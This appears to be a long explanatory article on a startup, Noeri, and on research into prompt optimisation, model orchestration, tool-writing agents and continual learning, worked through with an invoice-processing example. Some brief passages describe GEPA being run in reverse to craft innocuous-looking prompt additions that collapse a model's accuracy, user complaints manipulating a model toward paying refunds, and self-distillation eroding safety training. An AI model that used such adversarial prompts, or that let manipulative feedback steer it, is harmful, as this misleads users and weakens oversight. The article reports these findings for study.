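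The test cases also have to be held out, meaning the software must not see them while it works out a change. If it wrote the rule about delivery charges after reading these invoices, a better score on them shows little about how it will handle next month's. Even if the software never reads a held-out set, the set becomes less reliable with reuse because the scores reveal information about the cases. Suppose the loop proposes twenty useless changes, each of which alters the results on ten different invoices. There is about a two in three chance that at least one will score eight out of ten or better, and the reviewer is most likely to approve that one. The customer needs a supply of fresh cases and would be wise to keep some that Noeri never gets.

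Last, it needs a reviewer who knows invoices well enough to guess why a change might backfire, and who has time to check. In a small firm, the reviewer is probably the same clerk who corrects the agent and labels the test cases.

Noeri tested its loop on eight benchmarks. The company says its gains hold on tasks the AIs had never seen, which is the right thing to test. But benchmarks come with tasks and a scoring method, and a customer would have to prepare both itself.

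### The alternative of doing it yourself

Other companies sell tools for improving models and leave the work to the customer's engineers. SiliconANGLE compares Noeri with Thinking Machines Lab, led by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, which has also argued for a future with many models. Its Tinker service, released in 2025, fine-tunes open-weight models. An engineer writes a training program on an ordinary computer, and Tinker runs the heavy computation on rented processors. It calculates how the weights should change for a batch of examples, updates them, generates sample answers and saves the result for the engineer to download.

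With Tinker, the wholesaler's engineers would have to notice the problem with delivery charges themselves, collect the examples, write the score, decide when to stop training and run the comparison. Tinker is for training weights, so they would also have to work out for themselves whether a single sentence in the prompt might fix the problem for free. But they would know exactly what they had changed and why, without depending on a vendor's explanation. A wholesaler without engineers couldn't use Tinker. Noeri is aiming at companies that want the problem found as well as fixed, though either way the company has to supply the metric and the held-out invoices.

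Outsiders can't easily tell how much of Noeri's diagnosis is automatic. The company describes itself as working alongside its customers' teams, and its home page has no self-service sign-up, only a form where visitors say which agent they want to improve or build. Some of the early improvements may come from Noeri's own researchers studying a customer's logs. Customers might even get better results that way, but the service would be slower and more expensive to extend to thousands of companies than software that works without the researchers.

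## How can an AI improve its own instructions, tools and choice of models?

Noeri has not stated which methods its software uses to rewrite prompts, choose models or build tools, but published research covers all three, and members of Noeri's founding team wrote some of it. The papers show how much software can diagnose without a researcher reading the customer's logs, though nearly all their evidence comes from benchmarks.

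### Written criticism in place of a slope

In ordinary training, each weight's slope shows which way to move it. A sentence in a prompt has no slope because words can't be changed by small amounts, so *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) used written criticism to guide changes instead. Guestrin was a co-author, and Pan Lu joined for the *Nature* version, *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback* (2025).

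Suppose the wholesaler's invoice agent refers an invoice to a clerk because the total includes a delivery charge. A second model, usually a stronger one, receives the invoice, the agent's decision and the correct decision. It criticizes the decision in writing, pointing out that the goods matched the order and only delivery made the totals differ. It then uses that criticism to criticize the agent's prompt for not mentioning delivery. After a few invoices, it uses all the criticisms of the prompt to write a new version. The program tests this version on separate cases and keeps it only if the score rises.

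Like ordinary training, TextGrad works backwards from an error to its causes, so it can handle chains of models. If one model reads the invoice and another compares it with the order, TextGrad uses criticism of the comparison to produce criticism of the reading. Each link in the chain adds at most one model call per round.

In the prompt experiments, GPT-3.5 answered the questions and GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the criticism. Each run had 12 rounds of three training questions, so it used at most 36, plus a validation set for testing each new prompt. One task was to count objects in a list, such as the vegetables among somebody's shopping:

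| | Prompt for counting objects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before | "You will answer a reasoning question. Think step by step." A line about the answer's format follows. | 77.8% |
| After | "List each item and its quantity in a clear and consistent format." The prompt then says to add up the quantities, check that each item is relevant and double-check the total. | 91.9% |

The team compared TextGrad with DSPy, a program that adds worked examples to the prompt instead of rewriting the instructions. DSPy scored 84.9% on counting. Both programs scored 79.8% on sorting words, up from 76.7%, and 81.1% on school mathematics, up from 72.9%.

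The improved prompt is good general advice for counting, and it contains no fact that GPT-3.5 lacked. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found evidence that this may be typical in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They gave the criticising model deliberately wrong answers to the training questions. If criticism worked like a slope, these answers should have made the prompts worse, but accuracy did not fall significantly on science questions, logic puzzles or arithmetic. They think these methods probably improve mostly the format of answers and general habits, and rarely pick up a lesson from a particular question. The experiment could have missed small effects, since even the better-powered comparisons each had about a 79% chance of detecting a large one.

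That is a concern for the wholesaler, which needs the specific lessons. No model can work out from general knowledge that one supplier lists its delivery charges separately.

### A pool of prompts

If a program always edits its best prompt so far, it can get stuck with one that is good but hard to improve. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, keeps a pool instead. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a cycle with four steps:

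1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a few training cases, usually three.
2. Give a model the full record of each attempt, including tool calls, scores and any written feedback, and have it revise the prompt.
3. Run the revised prompt on the same few cases, and discard it if the score hasn't improved.
4. Otherwise, score it on every validation case and add it to the pool.

The more validation cases a prompt leads on, the more often the program picks it to edit. Say prompt A handles delivery charges, part deliveries and foreign currency, prompt B handles only credit notes, and prompt C handles delivery charges and foreign currency. C does nothing that A can't, so the program drops it. It then picks A three-quarters of the time and B the rest. B has a poor overall score, but later versions can still use its instructions for credit notes. On four tasks, this rule raised the average score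 by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the program always edited the best prompt.

One of GEPA's starting prompts read, in full, "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." It was used to write a second search query after the first had answered part of a question. The final prompt was about a page long and included advice drawn from failures. For instance, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, the next search should name the region.

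Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on six tasks: two sets of mathematics problems, answering questions from several Wikipedia articles, checking claims against Wikipedia, following exact instructions, and using an outside model without revealing private details. They compared it with other prompt methods, including MIPROv2, which chooses both instructions and worked examples, and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes weights. The average scores were:

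| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | – |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | – | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA used about 3,900 attempts per task on average, against 24,000 for GRPO, and all six GPT-4.1 mini runs cost $86 in total. GRPO still scored higher on one set of competition problems, 38% to 32%. GEPA also had more information to learn from than GRPO, which uses only a score. On the Wikipedia tasks, for example, GEPA's feedback listed the articles the system had failed to find. A clerk's note explaining a correction would serve the same purpose, so a company whose clerks leave no notes should expect GEPA to have a smaller advantage.

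GEPA needed few attempts but many known answers. Three of the tasks each had 150 training cases and 300 validation cases. If a company used the same number of invoices, a clerk who took five minutes to check each one would need 37.5 hours.

Prompts written for one model also worked fairly well on another. Those written for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 mini itself. A company that changes models could therefore keep much of the benefit.

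The team also ran GEPA in reverse, to find harmless-looking additions to a prompt that lowered the score. It produced a prompt with irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini's score on competition mathematics fell from 76% to 10%, and the model ended most of its answers with the placeholder from the format instructions instead of a number. A reviewer might have found the additions odd but would probably not have predicted this failure, so approving prompts just by reading them is risky.

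### Where the gains disappear

A test on newer models gave mixed results. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the revisions. On 250 mathematics problems, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen's from 82.8% to 90.4%. Qwen's new prompt fixed 22 problems and broke three, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Part of DeepSeek's gain came from writing answers in the format the checking program expected, which is useful but doesn't show better mathematics.

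On HotpotQA, one of the Wikipedia tasks, neither model improved. DeepSeek's score fell by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points, and for Qwen the search chose the one-line prompt it had started with. This doesn't contradict the original result, because this version of the task was easier. Agrawal and colleagues made the models search for articles, while Giummarra and colleagues supplied ten paragraphs that already contained the answer. Both models started above 80 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, so GEPA had less room to improve their scores.

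How much these methods improve a prompt depends a good deal on how well it was written to begin with. *ESPO* (2026) started with deliberately weak prompts that averaged 31.1%. GEPA raised the average to 70.9%, and ESPO's own method, which produces shorter prompts, raised it to 74.7%. But in a pilot by Giummarra and colleagues, neither GEPA nor a rival program could improve a carefully written prompt. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to try to make a model approve of users' actions about as often as people do, and GEPA found no improvement in about 8,000 scoring runs. A customer whose engineers have spent months on a prompt should expect a much smaller gain than one whose engineers wrote theirs in an afternoon.

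Searching can also manufacture gains. If a program tries *k* useless prompts on *n* cases and keeps the best, it will appear to have improved by roughly

σ/√*n* × √(2 ln *k*)

where σ measures how much the difference between the new and old scores varies from case to case. For GEPA's search on HotpotQA with DeepSeek, σ was 0.181, with 100 cases and nine prompts. The formula gives 0.018 × 2.1, or 3.8 points. The winning prompt had gained only 1.3 points on those cases, so its failure on new ones was no surprise.

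The formula is only a rough guide, and larger gains can vanish too. SkillOpt, the rival program, edits a page of advice that goes with the prompt. One of its edits raised Qwen's score on the selection cases from 62.0 to 77.6 but lowered its score on 500 new questions by 3.2 points. This result is the strongest argument in these papers for testing on held-out cases.

GEPA's long mathematics prompt for Qwen also increased the total text processed per answer by 63%, even though the answers arrived faster.

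Researchers are working on several of these problems. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) reduced the number of full validations from 30 to 20, and its variants did better in seven of ten combinations of model and task. *STEVE* (2026) found that criticizing correct answers can make a prompt worse, and that long runs on failures alone overfit. Choosing which failures to show the software resembles Guestrin's earlier problem of choosing where to put sensors. *AdaGEPA* (2026) reports that choosing failures deliberately produced better prompts early on, though an initial version did not consistently improve the final result.

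### A small model that directs larger ones

With prompt writing, someone else still has to choose the model. If the wholesaler gives an agent a list of available models and lets it choose, the agent may choose badly, because models are poor judges of when to call for help. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 passed most work to GPT-5 mini, its smaller relative, while the much weaker Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5. So they trained Qwen3-8B to choose better. Choi and Ximing Lu, both listed under NVIDIA, were co-authors.

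The trained model, Orchestrator-8B, works on a task for up to 50 turns. In each turn, it reasons about what to do next, calls a tool and reads the result. Its tools include web search, a program for running code, and other models such as GPT-5. It chooses between these models using short descriptions, which another model wrote based on how each one handled ten sample tasks.

Training rewards a correct answer, low cost, speed and the user's preferences about tools. An attempt that fails gets 0. For one that succeeds, the program puts each measure on a scale from 0 to 1 within the group of attempts, multiplies it by the importance the user gives it, and adds up the results. Suppose the wholesaler gives correctness an importance of 1 and cost 0.5, and ignores the rest. Four attempts at the same invoice might score like this:

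| Attempt | Result | Cost | Cost score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 2 cents | 1 | 1.50 | +0.99 |
| 2 | Right | 6 cents | 0.5 | 1.25 | +0.55 |
| 3 | Right | 10 cents | 0 | 1.00 | +0.11 |
| 4 | Wrong | 4 cents | 0.75 | 0 | −1.65 |

The last column is the group-relative advantage, which gives GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) its name:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*

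The mean reward is 3.75 ÷ 4, or 0.94, and the standard deviation is 0.57. For the first attempt, (1.50 − 0.94) ÷ 0.57 is about 0.99. Training makes the model's choices in that attempt more likely and those in the fourth much less likely. The expensive success has little effect. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the changes similar in size whether rewards run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 10. If all four attempts earn the same reward, they provide no training signal. Su and colleagues skipped any group with a standard deviation below 0.1.

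They trained on a public collection of questions and on synthetic tasks in ten fields, using 16 NVIDIA H100 processors. For the synthetic tasks, a language model generated a database, tools to operate it and user requests. An attempt succeeded if it made the right changes to the database and gave the user the required information.

The tests covered Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions; FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several sources; and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. Cost and time are averages per question over the first two:

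| System | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search and code | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 cents | 19.8 min |
| GPT-5 directing other models | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 cents | 13.6 min |
| Qwen3-8B directing them, untrained | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents | 18.3 min |
| Orchestrator-8B | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents | 8.2 min |

The comparison with untrained Qwen3-8B is the most informative, because the model and tools are the same. Training added between 6.5 and 7.9 points and cut the cost by two-thirds. The lead over GPT-5 is smaller and less certain. OpenAI reported 84.2% for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, more than Orchestrator-8B achieved, but Su and colleagues could not reproduce that figure in their own setup. The HLE scores cover only the questions without images. All the models are now over a year old, so these results don't show whether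 such savings hold against today's best models.

A small model that directs others also depends on which models it can use. When the team replaced those models with ones not used in its training, Orchestrator-8B still beat every other system they tried. But its HLE score fell to 22.0% and its τ²-Bench score to 48.8%, while its cost rose to 34.8 cents. A wholesaler that owned such a model would still need access to strong models, and some of the best are closed.

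The training method may be hard to use in a business because it makes several attempts at each task and compares them. That is harmless in an invented database, but the wholesaler can't pay the same invoice eight times to see which way works best. It would need a realistic copy of its order and payment systems for the model to practise on, and the study didn't test whether skills learned in such a copy carry over to the live systems.

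### Planning over several steps

AgentFlow, which involved Choi and Pan Lu, divides an agent's work among four parts and trains only one of them. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (2025), a planner chooses the next sub-goal and a tool. An executor runs the tool, and a verifier checks whether the result is valid and whether the system has enough information to answer. If not, a shared memory records what happened and the planner chooses again. Once the result passes both checks, a generator writes the answer. All four parts used Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion weights.

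It is hard to tell which steps led to a right answer. An agent might look up an order, misread a date, look again and then approve the correct payment, so even a successful attempt can include a mistake. Li and colleagues give every step the reward for the final answer, 1 or 0, instead of judging each step separately, and the program uses the formula above to compare eight attempts at the same question. A useless step in a successful attempt therefore gets undeserved credit, but over many questions such steps should appear about as often in failed attempts, so the effects should cancel out.

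Li and colleagues tested the system on ten benchmarks. Training the planner raised the average score from 47.2% to 57.3% on search questions, from 31.7% to 51.5% on mathematics and from 56.5% to 63.5% on science. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, the score rose from 17.2% to 33.1%. The system beat GPT-4o, a far larger model, in all four areas. However, the paper lists GPT-4o among the plain models rather than the tool-using ones, so it probably had to answer without a search engine. GPT-4o was also well over a year old at the time.

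A comparison of planners is more useful to a company deciding how to train an agent. With a small, untrained planner, the system averaged 38.5% on six of the benchmarks. Replacing that planner with GPT-4o added 5.8 points, while training it with reinforcement learning added 17.2. Fine-tuning it to imitate GPT-4o's plans lowered the average by 19.0 points.

By contrast, West and colleagues' small model learned common sense from GPT-3's statements and outperformed GPT-3. A statement about an everyday event is complete in itself, but a plan has to work even when a search fails or returns a misleading result. Li and colleagues argue that copying the words of good plans doesn't teach a model to recover from its own mistakes. If so, the wholesaler can't train a good invoice agent just by collecting records of a better one at work.

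The improvement also takes computation each time AgentFlow answers a question. It averaged 5.4 turns per GAIA question, with a limit of ten, and each turn involves a planner, an executor and a verifier. The benchmark questions each have one correct answer, so they don't show how the planner would behave when a tool spends money or a customer changes their mind halfway through.

### Making new tools

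Noeri advertises that its AI creates new tools when the existing ones fall short. In research, this usually means that a language model writes a short program, tests it and saves it for reuse. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that write a tool when a task needs one from those that build up a collection of tools by exploring. A system of the first kind might write a tool to subtract delivery charges when a task requires it.

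*Mem²Evolve* (2026) tested whether an agent gets better at writing tools with practice. The system saves lessons from earlier tasks and uses them when it writes a new tool. The experiment compared how often new tools passed their checks on the first try with and without these lessons. On two years of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the lessons raised that share to over 82% and cut the rounds of debugging by nearly 68%. On GAIA, the share rose by 56% in relative terms (a rise from 40% to 62%, for example, would be about that size). Fewer rounds of debugging mean fewer model calls and a lower cost. But a tool can pass its checks and still be the wrong one for the job, and neither benchmark involves a company's software, with its access rights and half-documented databases.

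Those debugging rounds are probably essential. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models by giving them a description of what was needed but no specification, much like a clerk's complaint. Even the best models struggled to write working tools in a single attempt. Some failures were in the tool's logic and others in its interface, the list of inputs and outputs that lets an agent use it. For example, the delivery tool might subtract correctly but expect the charge as a number when the agent supplies "£12 + VAT".

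Adding tools can do harm even if each one works, because the agent has to choose among them. According to the survey, a growing collection of tools can make a system more brittle. Someone at the wholesaler would also have to maintain programs that no employee wrote.

The broadest test combines all these changes. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent revised its own harness while its weights stayed the same. Given a general instruction to improve, it raised its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 65.2% to 73.2%. Its score on the 2026 AIME problems rose from 53.3% to 56.7%, or one more problem out of 30. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 82.0% to 77.2%. Another run, aimed at knowledge, raised the SimpleQA score to 88.0%, but the GPQA Diamond score dropped to 53.0%.

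An agent can therefore improve at what it is working on and get noticeably worse at something else, even when nobody touches its weights.

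## How can a model keep learning after it is deployed?

Rewriting a model's prompt doesn't change its weights, which limits what the model can learn. Some lessons are hard to put into words, and thousands of small ones won't fit on a page of instructions. One of Noeri's stated research aims is learning after deployment without forgetting, and several members of its team have published methods it might use. Any such method has to work even though new training tends to damage old skills and everyday work rarely supplies the right answers to train on.

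### Catastrophic forgetting

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, measured the damage. Jonas Hübotter, now at Noeri, was a co-author. The team fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B on undergraduate chemistry questions with correct answers written by GPT-4o. Its accuracy on new chemistry questions rose from 32.1% to 66.2%. Its scores on six tests of older abilities mostly fell:

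| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 74.3 | 35.3 |
| Writing short programs | 65.8 | 54.8 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 47.9 | 36.8 |
| General knowledge | 71.7 | 64.6 |
| Choosing a plausible next sentence | 62.0 | 55.0 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| Average | 65.5 | 53.4 |

All of the model's skills depend on the same weights, so training on chemistry made it worse at following instructions, even though nothing in the chemistry data taught it to ignore them. Suppose a single weight *w* affects two jobs, with an error of (*w* − 1)² on returns and (*w* − 3)² on quotations. Training on both jobs settles at *w* = 2, where each error is 1. Further training on returns alone moves *w* to 1, which reduces the error on returns to 0 but raises the error on quotations to 4. With billions of weights, there is often a setting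 that suits both jobs, but training on new data that contains no quotations does not push the weights towards it.

The obvious remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. This is hard for a company that starts from an open-weight model, because the model's maker may not have released the original training data.

The chemistry experiment also had a correct answer for every question, whereas the wholesaler's invoice agent mostly leaves behind error messages and clerks' notes.

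### Updating weights while reading

Text can serve as training data without anyone labelling it, because a model can learn by predicting each word from the words before it. In test-time training, a model learns this way from the text it is given, updating some of its weights as it reads.

The main attraction is that reading long documents takes less computation. Most language models use attention, which compares each new word with a stored record of every earlier one, so the computation per word grows with the length of the text. In 2024, Yu Sun and colleagues proposed a layer that replaces this record with a small model, which stays the same size however long the text gets. For each word, the layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and takes one training step that makes the small model better at predicting the value from the key.

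*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors included Sun, Choi and Guestrin, simplified the idea. It dropped the keys and values and trained the model directly to predict the next token, a word or word-fragment. After every 1,000 tokens it reads, the model takes one ordinary training step based on the average slope over those 1,000 predictions.

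A text of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel, therefore produces 128 updates. The model still uses attention for the latest 8,000 tokens so that it can use recent words before the updates have absorbed them. Only certain weights in the last quarter of the layers change, and each of those layers also has a similar block of fixed weights to protect earlier knowledge. In a version with 760 million weights, 88 million changed.

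An ordinary model is a poor starting point for this because its weights were trained to work well as they are, not after 128 updates. So during training, the team ran the updates on a sample text, measured the error along the way, and adjusted the *initial* weights to reduce it. In a small trial using a model without attention, the updates barely helped when they started from ordinary weights. When they started from weights trained this way, the model predicted text almost as well as one with full attention.

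The largest models had three billion weights. On texts of 128,000 tokens, test-time training predicted the next token slightly better than full attention and read the text 2.7 times as fast. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two other designs with a fixed-size memory, predicted less well by comparison as texts grew longer. In the 760-million-weight version, on texts of 8,000 tokens, the error fell only from 2.827 to 2.805, which means the model gave the correct next token about 2% more probability.

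Test-time training is poor at remembering details. In one test, Tandon and colleagues hid a pass key in a long irrelevant text. At 128,000 tokens, full attention retrieved the key 99% of the time, while test-time training retrieved it 6% of the time. A model with only the 8,000-token window scored 7%, so the updates didn't help. The method would therefore be a poor choice for a wholesaler looking for one clause in a long supply contract. Training on texts of 8,000 tokens also took 3.4 times as long as it did for a standard model.

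In these experiments, the model was reset to the same initial weights before each text, so it lost what it had learned from the previous one. The method gives a model a longer memory within a task, but the wholesaler's agent would still make the same mistake on Tuesday that it made on Monday.

### Learning from an error message

Self-distillation, in which a model serves as its own teacher, is probably the closest match to Noeri's plans for making lessons last. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for written feedback. Its co-authors include Andreas Krause, Thomas Kleine Buening and Guestrin.

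It relies on the fact that a model can often correct an answer once the prompt includes an explanation of what was wrong. The "student" is the model with only the task in its prompt. The "teacher" is the same model with the feedback added. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the model behaves next time as if it had already received the feedback. The team named the method SDPO, for self-distillation policy optimization. It minimizes

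*L*(θ) = Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π_θ(· | *x*, *f*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) )

Here *x* is the task, *f* the feedback, and *y*₍<ₜ₎ the student's answer up to position *t*. π_θ stands for the probabilities that a model with weights θ gives to each possible next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

It is zero when they are identical. The program treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed during each update. Otherwise, it could close the gap by removing the feedback's effect on the teacher.

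In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to *n*. Qwen3-8B answered with `range(1, n + 1)`, which stops just before *n* + 1 and therefore includes *n*. The feedback was "Don't include n." The corrected code would be `range(1, n)`, which is identical up to the letter *n*, so the next token decides the matter. With invented probabilities, the comparison at that point might look like this:

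| Next token | Student | Teacher | ln(teacher ÷ student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| `)` | 0.08 | 0.88 | +2.40 |
| Anything else | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

The KL divergence here is 0.90 × 2.20 − 0.08 × 2.40, or about 1.79. At words such as `def` and `return`, the teacher and student assign nearly the same probabilities, so the divergence is close to zero. Training makes the plus sign less likely and the bracket more likely, and changes the rest of the function very little. Neither a person nor the model has to write a correct answer, because the program only recalculates the probabilities of the answer it already has.

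A pass-or-fail score gives much less precise feedback. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used to train AgentFlow's planner, gives every token in a failed attempt the same group-relative advantage, so it penalizes `def` as much as the plus sign. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO has no signal to learn from, but SDPO can still learn from the error messages. If a task offers no written feedback, SDPO shows the teacher a successful attempt from the same group instead.

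Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO on 131 programming contest problems. Qwen3-8B scored 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO passed GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a score, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average, so the trained model takes less compute to run.

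The programming score of 48.8% isn't an estimate of how the model would do on new problems. The model apparently practised on the same 131 problems that it was later scored on, and half of the final checks had already supplied feedback during training. The comparison with GRPO is still fair, because both methods had the same advantage.

The results also depend on what the feedback contains. After 60 rounds of training, accuracy reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful attempts alone, and 48.3% with both. A company whose agent rarely succeeds at a task can therefore expect less improvement from its error logs. SDPO also depends on the model's ability to use feedback. It barely beat GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

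### Learning from users' replies

Most office work produces no error messages to learn from, but users do reply to the model. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) used the user's next message as feedback. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a yes or no. The model answers yes but adds that water is wet, and the user complains. When the complaint is included in the prompt, the extra words become less probable, so training makes the model less likely to produce them. If the user had instead asked an unrelated arithmetic question, the probabilities would have hardly changed, so the weights would have hardly changed either.

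The team trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations, which contained about 50,000 replies that users followed up on. One set came from a collection that kept only the conversations with complaints, corrections or requests for changes, about 3% of the original. The other was a random sample.

| Test | Before | Filtered | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference of an AI judge (AlpacaEval) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
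| Following exact instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard prompts, mainly mathematics and code | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, and some of them disappear with the random sample. But the data cost nothing to label, and the replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so Qwen3-8B was learning from complaints about other models' mistakes. A company's own logs might suit its model better. Imitating the logged replies worked much worse. It cut the smaller Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, partly because users had complained about many of those replies.

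In a second experiment, another model played a user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200, in over 95%. When the simulated user switched to the opposite taste, Qwen3-4B adapted its answers to match. The model playing the user also judged the answers, so the results show that the method can learn a consistent preference but are weak evidence of how real people would rate the answers.

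Training on users' replies can also make a model worse. If a builder complains about a correctly refused refund, training on that complaint pushes the model towards paying. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish honest feedback from manipulation. Even when a correction is valid, *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) warns that training on the correction of one fact can also change the style or level of detail, which nobody had complained about. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that repeated self-distillation may even erode a model's safety training when the feedback looks harmless. The wholesaler would be wise to train on its clerks' corrections and have a clerk check the builders' complaints rather than train on them directly.

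### Does self-distillation prevent forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues adapted the method to learn from examples of good work and called the result self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). The teacher's prompt includes an expert's answer. The student writes its own answer without seeing the expert's, and training adjusts the student's probabilities at each step of its own answer. On the chemistry questions, SDFT scored 70.2%, higher than ordinary fine-tuning, and the average score for older abilities fell only from 65.5 to 64.5. The team then trained one model on chemistry, tool use and medical questions in turn. The model kept its earlier skills with SDFT, but with ordinary fine-tuning it lost much of each skill once training on the next one began.

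They attribute this to on-policy learning, in which the model practises on its own answers, so its behaviour doesn't have to change much. SDFT uses about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and takes four times as long. A model with three billion weights did worse with SDFT than with ordinary fine-tuning, presumably because it was a poor teacher for itself.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that the comparison was unfair to ordinary fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues had chosen each method's settings by its score on the new task alone. Joshi and colleagues repeated the tool-use experiment with smaller steps and fewer examples per step. Ordinary fine-tuning then scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of its older abilities. They also chose settings for both methods by adding the gain on the new task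 to the change in old abilities:

| New task | Ordinary fine-tuning: gain / loss of old abilities | SDFT: gain / loss of old abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.7 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

SDFT is clearly better only on the bar exam. Joshi and colleagues also re-examined an experiment from *Retaining by Doing*, which Danqi Chen of Noeri's founding team co-wrote. That paper likewise argues that on-policy learning prevents forgetting. With different settings, ordinary fine-tuning matched GRPO on the experiment's new task and forgot almost nothing. On-policy learning may make good settings easier to find, but these results undermine the idea that it prevents forgetting by itself.

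SDPO fared worse in another outside test. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, one after another. With SDPO, the model's score on competition mathematics rose from 32.7% to 56.4% in the first stage but fell back to 34.4% by the end. Its tool-use score fell from 48.9% before any training to 9.9% at the end. With GRPO, the model learned more slowly but finished above its starting score in every category.

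Much of the trouble arises because the teacher changes along with the student. If the teacher picks up a flaw, it passes the flaw back to the student and strengthens it. Hübotter and colleagues therefore used teachers that lag behind the student. In one version, each step keeps 99% of the old teacher's weights and mixes in 1% of the student's. Without this lag, training eventually broke down. In Wang and colleagues' sequence, a teacher that moved 5% of the way toward the student at each step collapsed after the third stage, and its performance stayed near zero.

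A model's accuracy can collapse with little warning. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) describes a 300-step run in which a model whose teacher was replaced at fixed intervals fell from 74.4% accuracy at step 187 to zero at step 189 and never recovered. A schedule that replaced the teacher only after a confirmed improvement reached 80.6%. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the size of the weight changes nor the training error worked as an early sign of forgetting, so a company that updates weights has to retest old skills before each new version goes live. A few kinds of test may be enough. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, three (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as all nine.

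### Changing fewer weights

Another option is to leave almost all the weights unchanged. Noeri lists "lightweight updates" among its research topics. The best-known method of this kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021.

The weights in one part of a model form a grid, *W*, which might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes the grid and trains two thin ones beside it:

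new grid = *W* + *B* × *A*

If *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as *W*. Their product has the same dimensions as *W*, so it can adjust every weight, but only in combinations of eight patterns. That is often enough to teach a new format or a narrow task.

Suppose a model with eight billion weights has 32 layers, and the wholesaler adds LoRA to four such grids in each layer. Training then changes 8.4 million numbers, about 0.1% of the total. That cuts the memory needed for training from 128 gigabytes to just over 16, not counting intermediate results. The finished add-on is about 17 megabytes. The wholesaler could keep one file for each month and undo a bad update by loading the previous one.

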